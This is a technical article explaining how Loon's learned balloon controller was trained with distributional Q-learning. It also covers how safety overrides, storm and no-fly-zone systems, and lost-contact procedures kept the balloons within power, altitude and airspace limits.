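The reward describes only the last three minutes, while a good decision may take hours to pay off. Loon used a form of Q-learning, which learns the Q-function from experience. After every simulated step, the basic version corrects its estimate of an action's value like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation before the action, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is the highest estimate among the three actions available in s′, and γ is the discount factor, as before. The part in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that includes the reward just received. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

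Suppose, as an invented example, that γ is 0.995. A balloon that stayed in range forever without pumping would have a value of 200. The learner's current estimate for descending is 120. The balloon descends for three minutes, receives a reward of 0.8 and reaches a situation where the best action has a value of 130. The new estimate is 0.8 + 0.995 × 130, or about 130.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner raises its estimate for descending from 120 to about 121.

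The 130 is also an estimate, and the learner corrects it in the same way. Over many flights, these corrections raise the estimates for the decisions that led the balloon to a good wind, starting with the last ones before it arrived and working back to earlier ones.

A γ of 0.9 was high enough for the hourly steps in the earlier example, but it would be far too low for decisions every three minutes. At γ = 0.9, a reward three hours away would count for 0.2% of its full amount, compared with 74% at γ = 0.995.

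A long horizon also allows the learner to manage power in ways that take hours to show a benefit. Greaves and Castro report that trained controllers sometimes descend in the afternoon to store energy. The descent uses power, but it lets the balloon steer after dark by rising, which uses almost none.

The neural network estimates the values from its inputs because no two balloon situations are exactly the same, which makes a table of values impossible. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the error in the brackets. An adjustment made after one flight also changes the estimates for similar situations, including many that the network has not been trained on.

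### Learning a range of outcomes

Loon used QR-DQN (quantile regression deep Q-network), a version of Q-learning that estimates a distribution of possible outcomes for each action. Candido credits this distributional approach to Marc Bellemare, who led the Google team in Montreal, and to his collaborators Will Dabney and Rémi Munos.

A quantile is a value that a given share of outcomes fall below. If the 90% quantile for descending is 150, the total reward after descending should be below 150 in nine cases out of ten. QR-DQN learns several evenly spaced quantiles for each action and uses their average as the action's expected value.

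Plans A and B show the difference. Suppose the forecast has a 50% chance of being right, and the network estimates four quantiles for the number of hours the balloon will be in range under each plan.

| Plan | Lowest quantile | Second | Third | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Ordinary Q-learning would learn only the averages. But plan A never gives 5.5 hours, because the balloon either catches the returning wind or loses it. Balloon flights often have two distinct outcomes like this, and the four quantiles represent both.

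To learn a quantile, the algorithm moves its estimate up and down by different amounts. With N quantiles for each action, the update for quantile number i is:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α · average over j of [τᵢ − 1(Tⱼ < θᵢ)]

θᵢ is the current estimate, and τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2N is the share of outcomes that should lie below it. The expression 1(Tⱼ < θᵢ) equals 1 if the target Tⱼ is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. Each target is the reward just received plus a discounted quantile from the next situation:

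Tⱼ = r + γ · θⱼ(s′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest average there.

With four quantiles, the highest has τ = 7/8. Its estimate rises by 7/8 of the learning rate when a target is above it and falls by 1/8 of the learning rate when a target is below it. These movements balance when one target in eight lies above the estimate, which makes the estimate the 7/8 quantile of the targets. For plan A, half of the outcomes are nine hours, so the upward movements outweigh the downward ones until the estimate reaches nine hours.

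The neural network makes the corresponding changes to its weights by minimizing an error measure called the quantile Huber loss:

loss = |τᵢ − 1(u < 0)| · L(u), where u = Tⱼ − θᵢ

In the usual form, L(u) is u²/2 if u is between −1 and 1, and |u| − 1/2 otherwise. The squared part makes the corrections smaller as an estimate approaches its target, so the estimate settles instead of jumping back and forth. The linear part limits the effect of a single extreme outcome. Because of this smoothing, the learned values only approximate the true quantiles.

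Standard QR-DQN still chooses the action with the highest average, so learning the distribution does not make the controller cautious. If plan A averaged 7.1 hours, the controller would choose it over B despite the risk of getting only two hours. Learning the distribution helps during training, because predicting the good and bad outcomes separately gives the network more to learn from than a single average does. In other tasks this has often led to better policies, though it is less clear why it helps so much.

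### Many simulators, one learner

One simulated balloon would have taken far too long to collect the necessary experience, so Loon built a system that ran on many computers. *Systems and Methods for Navigating Aerial Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's main parts. Loon filed this patent application in October 2019, three months after the Peru flight.

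Simulators fly balloons with a policy and divide each flight into frames, one for each time step. Each frame contains features such as the state of the balloon and the winds. The frames go into a store called a replay buffer. A learning program draws random sets of frames from the buffer, uses them to update the neural network and saves the new policy.

Random selection keeps the network from training on one long flight at a time. Two frames three minutes apart are almost identical, and a balloon may spend several hours in the same wind. If the learner used frames in order, it would keep adjusting its weights for that wind and could lose what it had learned elsewhere. A random sample mixes day and night, near and far, and many different wind patterns. The learner can also use a frame more than once, which saves simulation time.

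The application also describes running several such systems in parallel under a coordinator, which gives each one its settings and a start time. An evaluation server scores the resulting policies, and any policy that reaches a set threshold goes to a separate server for use in flight. Engineers could compare reward formulas or network settings this way without supervising each run by hand. The controller Loon flew could therefore be the best of many attempts rather than the result of a typical training run.

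Candido says the machine took a few weeks to build its controller. If it simulated ten million hours of flight in three weeks, it ran the equivalent of about 20,000 balloons flying in real time. At one decision every three minutes, ten million hours would include about 200 million decisions. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and "tens of millions" of hours could mean several times as many decisions.

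### A self-correcting design

Bellemare and colleagues credit data augmentation and a "self-correcting design" with overcoming the problem of learning from imperfect data. The term "self-correcting" fits how the system handled errors both in training and in flight.

During training, the learner could correct its mistakes by acting on them in simulation. Suppose it overestimates the value of descending at dusk. Its simulated balloons then do so more often, run short of power before morning and receive less reward than predicted. These flights enter the replay buffer, and the learner lowers its estimate. With only old flight records to learn from, it might never see what happens after such a descent, so the error could remain.

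In flight, the controller could correct a decision based on a bad forecast because it chose an action every three minutes instead of committing to a route. Each choice used a new wind column that included the balloon's latest measurements. If the expected wind was missing at 9,000 Pa, for example, the values of all three actions changed, and the controller could turn back or keep searching. Training in noisy winds had given it extensive practice with such forecast errors.

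Neither kind of correction could remove every difference between the simulator and the real world. Wind noise prepared the controller for bad forecasts, but a simulated pump might still use less power than a real one, or a simulated balloon might climb too fast. The controller would then learn to fly a balloon that behaved slightly differently from the real one. Engineers call such differences the sim-to-real gap, and Candido writes that the first flight was meant to show whether the gap would be a showstopper.

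### What the network cost to run

After training, choosing an action took very little computing. A companion patent application with the same title, by Candido, Gong and Gendron-Bellemare (2021), describes the steps. A computer assembles input describing the balloon's current situation, runs it once through the trained network and selects an action. Flight software converts the action into commands for the balloon, and the process repeats with new input.

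Running the network once takes a few million simple operations. Its seven layers of 600 units have about 2.2 million connections between them, each requiring one multiplication, and the input and output layers add more. An ordinary processor can do this in a few milliseconds, and the controller had three minutes. A tree search that considered 60 million branches would have to simulate the balloon's movement along each one, then start over when the wind estimate changed.

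Running the trained network took little computation, not counting the wind estimates, which Loon still had to update as measurements came in. Training took weeks of computing, but Loon did it only once for each controller and could then use the same network for every suitable balloon in the fleet. The network ran in Loon's data center as part of the fleet control system, so it did not draw on the balloons' batteries.

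Candido saw this as a way to avoid the usual choice between a careful plan that takes a lot of computing and a quick one that relies on a simplified model. The learned controller could train on long simulated flights with a detailed model of the balloon and still respond quickly. But it was less flexible than a tree search. Engineers can adapt a tree search to a new pump or a different target distance just by changing its model, while a trained network may need more training in the simulator.

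## What kept the controller from exhausting the battery or damaging the balloon?

Loon limited the learned controller's use of power at three stages. During training, the reward discouraged pumping. A controller could then enter service only if it used no more power on average than StationSeeker. In flight, a safety layer between the controller and the balloon could override the controller by replacing a command that would breach a fixed limit.

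Candido describes only in general terms the "safety assurance layer" that Loon put around the neural network to keep it steering the balloon safely. The limits known from other sources all concern the balloon's condition, not its distance from the station.

### Why the power penalty could not protect a balloon

The power factor in the reward does not depend on the battery's charge. With the illustrative values used earlier, three minutes of pumping reduces the reward by 20% both at noon, when the sun supplies more power than the balloon needs, and at 4 a.m., when the battery may have an hour's charge left.

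The network could still learn to save power at night, since a simulated balloon that ran out of power would presumably earn little reward afterwards. But the controller chose the action with the highest average result, so it could choose an action with a small risk of disaster for a likely gain.

Suppose descending has a 97% chance of leading to a value of 150 and a 3% chance of emptying the battery, which leads to a value of 0. The average is 145.5, so if staying at the same altitude has a value of 120, the controller descends. If 30 balloons do this on the same night, about one of them will run out of power.

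A larger penalty would make such gambles rarer, but it would also discourage safe descents. To make staying the better choice here, the penalty would have to lower the value of a successful descent by more than 26 points. It would lower the value of a midday descent by a similar amount, even though there is no danger then and power is plentiful.

### Why an average could not protect one either

The acceptance rule compared average power use, so a controller could pass even if it sometimes used far too much. Suppose StationSeeker uses 400 Wh a night for pumping, and a new controller uses 300 Wh on nine nights and 1,200 Wh on the tenth. The new controller passes because it averages 390 Wh, but the tenth night could empty the battery.

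Such nights are more likely when a balloon is just outside the 50 km circle around its station. tkukurin reports that the learned controller used more power, 55 W, when the balloon was 50 to 100 km from its station. A balloon stuck there until morning could therefore use much more power than usual, just when another change of altitude would help it most.

The rule was still useful for comparing controllers. Without it, engineers could have raised TWR50 by letting the new controller pump more, leaving less power for the phone equipment and other systems that shared the battery.

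The evaluation server that Candido and colleagues describe could run every candidate policy through the same simulated flights. A high score was a limited test of safety, because a policy can earn a high total reward over the whole set and still do badly in a few flights.

### What the safety layer had to prevent

The guide to the Balloon Learning Environment names four critical failures: running out of power, flying too low, and superpressure that is too high or too low. Superpressure is the difference in pressure between the inside of the envelope and the surrounding air. The guide says a safety layer partly protects the simulated balloon against each failure, though they can still happen in extreme conditions. The guide does not give the thresholds or the commands the layer substitutes.

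The simulator's safety layer probably resembles Loon's in outline. *Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves, Candido and colleagues, 2021), the citation entry for the software, lists Candido and Sameera Ponda as authors, and both also co-wrote the *Nature* paper on the learned controller. This overlap doesn't establish that the real balloons had the same rules or limits.

The documents on Loon's real fleet cover the four failures unevenly.

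| Failure | What to monitor | Documented for Loon's balloons |
|---|---|---|
| Battery runs out | Charge, load and time until sunrise | Automatic cutoffs inside the battery pack; a low-power mode mentioned in a patent application |
| Flying too low | Altitude | Normal operation above 50,000 ft |
| Superpressure too high | Pressure difference across the envelope | An earlier rule to ascend near the maximum operating pressure |
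| Superpressure too low | Pressure difference across the envelope | Ballast to drop, with a plan to automate the drops |

The real-fleet entries for altitude and battery charge describe where the balloons flew and how the hardware protected itself, but they don't document a navigation override.

A minimum altitude mattered because other aircraft fly below the balloons. Slides from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, show no other traffic above 50,000 ft (15.2 km) and describe Loon's balloons as always above that altitude. In a standard atmosphere, the air pressure there is about 11,600 Pa. A balloon at 11,000 Pa, the lowest altitude in Loon's usual range, is about 300 m higher. If it descended at 1,000 Pa an hour, it would cross 50,000 ft after 36 minutes, or 12 "descend" decisions in a row.

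A simple rule can guard against sinking too low by changing "descend" to "stay" as the balloon nears its lower altitude limit, and to "ascend" if the balloon is already below it. The rule has to take effect far enough above the limit to allow for the balloon's slow response, because a balloon that cools or leaks can keep sinking after its pump stops.

### Too much pressure by day, too little by night

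Superpressure is harder to manage because it depends heavily on temperature. Too much superpressure strains the envelope and may burst it. If superpressure falls to zero, the envelope goes slack and loses volume, and the balloon begins to sink.

Changing altitude has little effect on superpressure by itself. As the pump adds air and the balloon descends, the pressures inside and outside rise by about the same amount. But sunlight warms the gas inside, and on a cold night it can become colder than the surrounding air. In an envelope that doesn't stretch, the gas laws give:

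S = S₀ + (P + S₀) · δ/T

S is the superpressure, and S₀ is what it would be if the gas inside were at the same temperature as the air outside. P and T are the pressure and temperature of the outside air, with T in kelvins, and δ is how much warmer the gas is than that air. Because P is larger at lower altitudes, the same temperature difference changes S more there.

Take an invented balloon with S₀ = 400 Pa in air at −55 °C, or 218 K.

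| Condition | Superpressure at 6,000 Pa (high) | Superpressure at 10,500 Pa (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny day, gas 25 °C warmer than the air | 1,134 Pa | 1,650 Pa |
| Gas at the same temperature as the air | 400 Pa | 400 Pa |
| Cold night, gas 8 °C colder than the air | 165 Pa | 0 Pa |

Flying lower brings the balloon closer to both limits. On a sunny day it strains the envelope further, and on a cold night it can remove any remaining superpressure.

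Loon's *Zero Pressure tutorial w Ballast* (2017) is consistent with this calculation. It warns that any balloon, however healthy, will lose superpressure if the night is cold enough and the altitude low enough. It also mentions an earlier rule that made a balloon ascend when it came too close to its maximum operating pressure. Venting air to climb into thinner air reduces the daytime strain by about 500 Pa between the two altitudes in the table.

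A loss of superpressure is harder to reverse with a steering command. The valve releases air because the pressure is higher inside the balloon than outside, so opening it achieves little once that difference is gone. Loon could instead drop weight, and it began carrying ballast for this purpose in 2016, partly to extend the lives of balloons in poor condition. By 2017 the company wanted to automate the drops because the special cases had become too complicated to handle by hand.

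The tutorial also reports that Loon's envelopes had lower limits than the company first thought, which left little margin for error. Temperature and wear changed what a balloon could safely do, so a threshold that was right at launch could be wrong months later.

### One night on the battery

A battery rule needs to consider more than the current charge. A balloon with 950 Wh left may be in trouble at 2:30 a.m. but comfortable at 5 a.m. What matters is how much energy will be left over after the balloon has powered its other equipment until sunrise:

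spare energy = charge − (constant load × hours until sunrise) − reserve

The reserve covers errors in the estimate and the first weak sunlight of the morning. At night, staying at one altitude does not change the spare energy, because the charge and the energy needed to reach sunrise fall by the same amount. Rising barely changes the spare energy, and pumping reduces it by exactly the energy the pump uses.

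In this invented example, the battery is about the size of Loon's. It has a capacity of 3,500 Wh and holds 3,400 Wh at sunset, 6 p.m., and the night lasts 12 hours. The constant load is 200 W, the pump draws another 250 W when it runs, and the reserve is 250 Wh. Running the pump for an hour lowers the balloon to an altitude where the air pressure is 1,000 Pa higher.

The constant load will use 2,400 Wh before morning, so the balloon starts the night with 750 Wh to spare. That is enough for three hours of pumping, or 3,000 Pa of descent. The controller can use this energy all at once or a little at a time.

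| Time | What happens | Charge | Needed until sunrise, with reserve | Spare energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | Sunset; balloon at 8,000 Pa | 3,400 Wh | 2,650 Wh | 750 Wh |
| 7:00 p.m. | Balloon begins to descend | 3,200 Wh | 2,450 Wh | 750 Wh |
| 8:30 p.m. | Balloon stops at 9,500 Pa | 2,525 Wh | 2,150 Wh | 375 Wh |
| 1:00 a.m. | After rising to 7,000 Pa, balloon begins to descend again | 1,625 Wh | 1,250 Wh | 375 Wh |
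| 2:30 a.m. | Balloon at 8,500 Pa; further descent blocked | 950 Wh | 950 Wh | 0 Wh |

Suppose the controller is steering the balloon down to a good wind at 9,000 Pa. At 2:30 a.m., it again chooses "descend", but the rule replaces this with "stay" because there is no spare energy. The balloon stops 500 Pa short of that wind. It can still rise, but it can't come back down until the sun supplies enough power for the pump.

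The battery is still 27% full at this point, but if the pump kept running, the balloon would draw 450 W and empty its battery at about 4:37 a.m., almost an hour and a half before sunrise. At 5 a.m., a charge of 950 Wh would be enough to run the pump until sunrise, with 500 Wh to spare. A fixed minimum charge would therefore be too strict late in the night or too loose early on.

A controller that uses its spare energy early has fewer choices before dawn. Greaves and Castro point out this difficulty in the simulator. Descending in the afternoon on solar power reduces this problem. In the example, a balloon that starts the night 1,000 Pa lower has already made a descent that would have used a third of its spare energy after dark.

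### When the estimate is wrong

The rule depends on an estimate of the constant load, which may be too low if, for example, heaters run longer than expected on a cold night. If the load were 220 W instead of 200 W, the balloon would use an extra 240 Wh over the night, almost the whole reserve.

Checking the real charge every few minutes corrects much of this error. By 1 a.m., the higher load would have reduced the measured spare energy from 375 to 235 Wh. The pump would then stop at about 1:52 a.m. instead of 2:30. The rule would still underestimate the load for the rest of the night, but the balloon would draw only about 83 Wh from the reserve, leaving 167 Wh at sunrise.

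The same frequent checks can make the pump switch on and off repeatedly. If a heater switches off for a few minutes and spare energy rises slightly above zero, the controller could pump for three minutes before the rule blocks it again. A practical rule can avoid this by requiring a larger recovery before pumping resumes. For example, it could block descent when spare energy reaches zero and allow it again only above 100 Wh, so that the balloon doesn't start and stop its pump for a change of only 50 Pa.

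Even when it works as designed, a rule of this kind can't keep a balloon powered overnight if it reaches sunset with too little charge. In the example, a balloon with 2,200 Wh at sunset couldn't power its constant load until morning even if the pump never ran. The only remedy would be to switch off part of that load, such as the phone equipment.

### What ran on the balloon and what ran on the ground

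Loon ran the learned network in its data center and sent the network's choices to the balloon. In the system Candido and colleagues describe, a flight computer converts "descend" into commands that include running the ACS fan motor at a set wattage. Loon could therefore check the choices on the ground, the commands on the balloon, or both.

A safety check run on the ground can use a lot of information, including weather forecasts and the state of the whole fleet, while one run on the balloon can use fresh measurements and doesn't depend on a satellite message. Not depending on a satellite message matters most for faults that can do damage within seconds.

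Loon built some protection into the battery itself. Its design document for the Hydra battery pack lists voltage, current and temperature faults that cause the pack to disconnect its charging path, its discharging path or both. The balloon can still have power during a charging fault because the discharging path can stay on.

These cutoffs protect the battery more than the flight. If the voltage falls too low at 4 a.m., disconnecting the discharging path can prevent damage to the cells, but it also cuts off battery power to the balloon's other equipment. The rule in the example night has to act hours earlier, while the battery still has enough energy to last until sunrise.

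The flight electronics also monitored the hardware for faults. According to Alexander and colleagues, these computers "latched" a fault, keeping it on record until the fleet management system on the ground acknowledged it. This prevented brief faults from being missed between reports.

Loon did not update the software on these computers after launch because it wanted them to be very reliable and predictable. But the balloons' limits could change over months of flight, so the natural solution was to keep the checking program on the balloon fixed and send it new limits from the ground. A worn envelope, for instance, would need a lower maximum pressure.

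The evidence points to a division of this kind, though it doesn't establish where each navigation limit ran. Loon's slides at ICAO list "Full override / automation constraint authority" among the features of its command system. People on the ground could therefore overrule the automation and limit what it was allowed to do. Automatic health monitoring alerted them when a balloon needed attention, so they did not have to watch every pump and battery in the fleet.

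### Whether the controller learned with the overrides on

Loon does not appear to have said whether its learned controllers trained with the overrides active. In the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator, the safety layer is part of the simulated balloon, so it affects agents during training. Loon's controllers could have trained in a similar way, but the simulator does not prove that they did.

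The difference matters because an override changes what an action does. In the earlier example, the balloon rises to 7,000 Pa during the night. A controller trained without overrides may choose its actions as if the balloon could descend to 9,000 Pa before dawn. In flight, the safety layer stops the descent at 8,500 Pa, perhaps in a wind that carries the balloon away from its station until morning. The override protects the battery, but the controller's earlier decisions depended on reaching 9,000 Pa.

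A controller trained with the rule active would have encountered this outcome many times, and could learn to save energy for the later descent or to stay low in the first place. To do this, it needs inputs that show when an override is near. Battery charge and the sun's height provide much of that information. Candido and colleagues also list the balloon's operating mode (normal, low-power or fallback) and its latest action among the possible inputs, which would help the network detect when its actions had stopped taking effect.

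The learning formula also has to exclude blocked actions. In the earlier Q-learning example, the best action in the next situation had a value of 130, which gave a target of about 130.2. Suppose that action is another descent, which an override would block, and the best permitted action, "stay", has a value of only 110. The target then falls to about 110.3. Using the higher target would overvalue the earlier decision by almost 20 points, and the error would spread to the decisions before it.

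The learner can avoid this by leaving out blocked actions when it looks for the best one, or by recording what happened after the controller chose "descend" and the balloon stayed where it was. With the second method, the learner gradually learns that "descend" and "stay" have the same result when the battery rule applies.

Training with overrides can also encourage a controller to rely on them. If a blocked descent uses no power and brings no penalty, the controller can command one every three minutes until sunrise without reducing its reward. The balloon stays safe only because the override works every time. A small penalty for each override would discourage this, though it might also make the controller avoid useful maneuvers close to the limit.

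Loon also does not appear to have reported how often the overrides acted in flight. Any count would depend on what Loon treated as a single override. In the worked example of one night, a controller that made a decision every three minutes and kept commanding a descent from 2:30 a.m. until sunrise would be overridden 70 times, but an engineer might reasonably call the whole period one event. It would be more useful to know how many nights included an override, how much energy was left, and how far the balloon drifted afterwards.

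### Limits inside the learning problem

Instead of correcting the controller's commands, Loon could have made the limits part of what the controller had to learn. The standard mathematical form for this is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a problem by its situations, actions and rewards, and by the chances of moving from one situation to another. The constrained version adds a cost and limits how large its expected total may be:

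maximize the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

For the battery, the cost could be 1 if the balloon runs out of power during the night and 0 otherwise. Setting d to 0.01 would then allow a failure on one night in 100. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ (lambda) during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

C is the failure rate in recent simulated flights, and η (eta) controls the size of the adjustment. λ rises when the balloons fail more often than the limit allows, increasing the penalty for failure, and falls when they fail less often. Engineers choose an acceptable failure rate, and the algorithm finds the penalty needed to reach it.

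This still limits only the average failure rate. Suppose a bold policy keeps a balloon in range for six hours a night but empties its battery on 3% of nights, while a cautious policy gives five hours and empties the battery on 0.5% of nights. If these are the only choices and the limit is 1%, the best solution is to use the bold policy on a random 20% of nights and the cautious one on the rest. This averages 5.2 hours in range and a 1% failure rate, but the balloon still has a 3% risk of emptying its battery on each bold night.

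Loon's acceptance rule was a constraint of the same general form. It limited a controller's pump energy to StationSeeker's average, but Loon applied it only after the controller was trained. Applying the limit during training could have produced controllers that met it more reliably, but it would not have protected an individual balloon on a given night.

Simulation cannot confirm that a controller meets a permitted failure rate of zero. A controller that completes 1,000 independent simulated nights without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An override compares the battery's actual charge with the limit, so it can respond when the simulator was wrong.

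A safety override acts too late to correct earlier decisions. For example, blocking a descent at 2:30 a.m. cannot undo the controller's decision to rise at 10 p.m. Constrained learning complements the override because it can teach the controller to plan for the limit, while the override catches cases where the plan fails. Training with the overrides active provides some of the same benefit without a formal constraint.

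Some newer safety filters act before a vehicle reaches its limit. *Safe reinforcement learning control for adaptive station-keeping of a stratospheric airship* (2026) combines a learned controller with a filter based on a control barrier function, which measures how far the vehicle is from danger and limits how quickly it may get closer. The paper reports a formal guarantee of obstacle avoidance that doesn't require precise wind information. The tests were in simulation, and such a guarantee holds only as far as the vehicle model is accurate.

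The same idea can be applied to the worked night by using the spare energy, B, as the distance from danger. Since only pumping reduces B after dark, the filter could require:

pump power ≤ αB

If α is 1 per hour, a balloon with 750 Wh to spare may run its 250 W pump normally. Once B falls below 250 Wh, the filter permits less and less power, so the descent slows gradually instead of stopping suddenly at zero. A pump that can run only at full power would have to stop at 250 Wh, leaving an hour of pumping unused. The simple override would let the controller use that last hour, but the balloon would have a smaller margin if the night turned out colder than expected.

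## What guarded against storms, forbidden airspace and lost contact?

Loon used separate systems in its data centers to protect balloons from dangers that checks on battery, altitude and pressure could not detect, such as a thunderstorm growing beneath a balloon or a closed border downwind. These systems could rule out part of a balloon's altitude range or replace its steering controller, whether hand-built or learned, for a few hours. If a balloon lost contact with the ground, its own computers took over.

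### Staying above storms

Loon's balloons flew above almost all weather, but storms below could still damage them. Turbulence and electrical activity could break mechanical parts and electronics, and tall clouds could cool the helium enough to make a balloon lose lift.

Loon tracked storms with two sets of data from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, which arrived every 15 minutes. One was an index of storm activity called the Convective Diagnostic Oceanic (CDO), which came from satellites and so covered oceans as well as land. The other was the height of the cloud tops. From these, Loon's software calculated a "safe altitude floor" for each point on the map, using everything within 100 km of it:

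- If the storm index reached 2.5 anywhere in that area, the floor was at least 60,000 feet (18.3 km).
- The floor was also at least 5,000 feet above the highest cloud top in the area.

The higher of the two applied. The table shows how this would affect a balloon that can normally fly between 5,500 and 10,500 Pa. The storms are invented, and the pressures assume a standard atmosphere.

| Highest storm index | Highest cloud top | Safe altitude floor | Pressure at the floor | Share of the balloon's range still open |
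|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30,000 ft | 35,000 ft | Below the balloon's range | 100% |
| 1.8 | 50,000 ft | 55,000 ft | 9,120 Pa | 72% |
| 2.7 | 48,000 ft | 60,000 ft | 7,170 Pa | 33% |
| 3.1 | 57,000 ft | 62,000 ft | 6,510 Pa | 20% |

A strong storm could therefore rule out two-thirds or more of the altitudes available to a controller. If none of the remaining winds led back to the station, the balloon had to drift away until the storm weakened. Descending afterwards also took pump power. At the rate in the earlier battery example, returning from 7,170 to 9,000 Pa would use about 460 Wh, more than half of what that balloon could spare in a night.

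The 100 km radius gave a balloon time to climb. At 1,000 Pa an hour, going from 9,000 to 7,170 Pa takes about 1 hour 50 minutes. A balloon drifting toward a storm at 10 m/s needs 2 hours 47 minutes to cover 100 km, so it would be high enough in time, but at 20 m/s it would reach the storm before it finished climbing. Storms could also form directly under a balloon, which could then only climb. Flight engineers could speed up the climb by dropping some of the powder the balloon carried as ballast.

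Loon's software treated each storm as a no-fly zone below the safe altitude floor, adding the zone when the storm formed and removing it when the storm faded. The steering controllers already had to avoid closed airspace, so Loon could use the same logic for storms. A controller could send the balloon above the zone or into a wind that led around it. Alexander and colleagues report that this worked for both the older controllers and the learned ones. The learned controller in the *Nature* paper only kept station, but the versions in regular service also avoided storms and restricted areas. Loon does not appear to have explained how much of this avoidance the networks learned in training and how much came from rules outside them.

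A rule based on clouds and storm activity cannot prevent all damage from turbulence. In December 2016, several balloons had trouble while crossing the Andes in clear weather. Their data suggested that gravity waves had shaken them so hard that the equipment hanging below swung up and hit the envelope.

Loon was still working on storm protection when it closed. Van Bekkum's February 2021 patent application, *Storm Avoidance System for LTA Vehicle*, describes a mechanism that opens a valve to release air so that the balloon rises above the storm. The system could also land the balloon if it was near an area with few people. The application does not show that Loon flew this design.

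### Staying out of closed airspace

A typical Loon flight passed over 15 countries and crossed borders more than 200 times. Loon needed permission from each country, and some did not give it. Brookings' *Can Google fly its internet balloons wherever it wants* notes that the first nonstop balloon flight around the world, in 1999, also needed China's approval.

Loon's no-fly zones included countries that had not given general permission, military areas, and places where a crossing would have given air traffic controllers a lot of extra work. One of its route maps marked Cuba, Venezuela, Europe, Asia, and North and East Africa as no-fly zones, along with smaller areas elsewhere. Every 30 minutes, the software collected official notices to pilots about temporary hazards such as rocket launches.

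Cartographer, the long-range route planner, kept balloons away from no-fly zones by assigning them long travel times. Its map initially put points inside a zone 100 days from the destination. As it calculated the rest of the map, the high values spread to places where the wind might carry a balloon into the zone.

Suppose a short route takes six days but has a 20% chance of ending in a no-fly zone, which counts as 100 days. If Cartographer averages the possible results, the route's value is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 100, or 24.8 days, so the balloon would choose a 12-day detour that avoids the zone. At a 5% risk, the short route's value would be 10.7 days, and the balloon would take the short route.

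Loon also used a system called Oracle to estimate the risk to each balloon already in the air. Oracle simulated the balloon's coming days many times, starting each simulation from the same forecast but adding different random noise to the winds. The simulator used most of the software that flew the real fleet, so the simulated balloons steered much as the real one would. If 26 of 100 simulated flights entered a no-fly zone, the estimated risk was 26%.

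When a balloon's risk of entering a no-fly zone was too high, the dispatch system temporarily assigned it to a separate controller called AwayNoFly. This controller ignored the station and followed a Cartographer map that led away from all no-fly zones. It kept control until the balloon reached a place where its chance of entering a zone after 12 hours was below 10%. The balloon's usual dispatcher remained responsible for it, so the dispatcher didn't have to reschedule its other balloons for a short detour.

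### One balloon near a border

In this invented example, a learned controller is keeping a balloon near its station, 120 km west of a closed border. Oracle runs 100 simulated flights at a time, and the dispatch system intervenes when the risk reaches 20%. The 20% is illustrative, since Loon could adjust its thresholds.

| Time | What happens | Simulated flights that enter the zone |
|---|---|---|
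| Noon | Winds are light, and the learned controller keeps the balloon in range | 3 of 100 |
| 6:00 p.m. | A new forecast shows strong winds toward the border at every altitude by morning; AwayNoFly takes over | 26 of 100 |
| 7:30 p.m. | The balloon has climbed from 8,000 to 6,500 Pa, where an 8 m/s wind still blows to the southwest | 22 of 100 |
| 9:30 p.m. | The balloon is about 160 km from the border | 15 of 100 |
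| 1:30 a.m. | The balloon is about 240 km from the border and returns to its usual dispatcher | 8 of 100 |

At 6 p.m., the balloon is still in nearly calm air over its station. A controller designed only to maximize time in range might well stay there until the strong winds arrive, when the balloon could not escape at any altitude. AwayNoFly instead uses the southwest wind to leave while that wind lasts.

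The detour takes the balloon out of the 50 km circle at about 9:15 p.m., and the balloon is about 170 km from its station when AwayNoFly stops controlling it. If it returns at 5 m/s, it will be back in range at about 8:20 a.m. Those 11 hours out of range would lower its TWR50 for a two-day flight by 23 percentage points.

The balloon's risk at 1:30 a.m. is not zero, but Oracle keeps recalculating it. If the winds change again, AwayNoFly can take over before the balloon gets close to the border. As with the pump rule, the threshold for release is lower than the threshold for takeover, which prevents constant switching.

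These percentages are only as accurate as the simulations. With 100 simulated flights, a result of 8% is consistent with a true risk of about 4% to 15%. Simulating more flights would narrow that range but would not correct errors caused by wind noise that was too weak or had the wrong pattern.

Loon's software prioritized power for avoiding no-fly zones over power for phone service or ordinary station-keeping. But every method of avoidance depended on the ACS, and if the pump failed, the balloon could drift into a country that had not given permission to fly there. The software looked for early signs of failure by comparing each pump's speed with that of a healthy one, though this mainly detected long-term wear in the bearings. The company was also working on a version with two pumps, so that a balloon could still avoid closed airspace and reach a landing site if one failed.

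Alexander and colleagues call Loon's record of avoiding no-fly zones excellent but do not say how many times balloons entered one. They acknowledge that the system could not guarantee balloons would stay out, because the wind forecasts were too poor.

### Flying without contact

The learned controller ran in a data center, so it could not steer a balloon that had lost contact. To make losing contact less likely, each balloon had links to two satellite networks, Iridium and Inmarsat, and to Loon's own high-speed radio network where it was available.

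The satellite links were slow even when they worked. A message from the balloon took 5 to 20 seconds to arrive through Iridium and usually 50 to 90 seconds through Inmarsat, and each network carried at most one message a minute. So the balloon's computers had to act first in an emergency such as a sudden loss of altitude.

If all the links failed, the onboard software did the following:

- It moved the balloon to the last altitude that the ground had ordered and kept it there.
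- It kept the pressure in the envelope from rising too high.
- It followed the last instructions it had received about how much battery charge to keep through the night.
- It began a descent if contact did not return within a set time, such as three hours.

The software could also steer the balloon away from densely populated areas before bringing it down.

Suppose the balloon in the example loses contact at 9:30 p.m. It stays at 6,500 Pa, and the 8 m/s wind carries it another 86 km by 12:30 a.m., when the three-hour limit expires and it starts down. With a 12-hour limit, it could drift almost 350 km before starting down, perhaps into closed airspace. A limit of a few minutes would prevent this but would end many flights because of brief radio problems.

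To start the descent, small explosive charges released blades at the top of the balloon. The blades cut holes in the plastic and let the helium out. Each balloon had two such cutters in case one failed. For an earlier model, slides that Google prepared for ICAO give descent times of about 60 minutes with one cutter and 90 minutes with the other.

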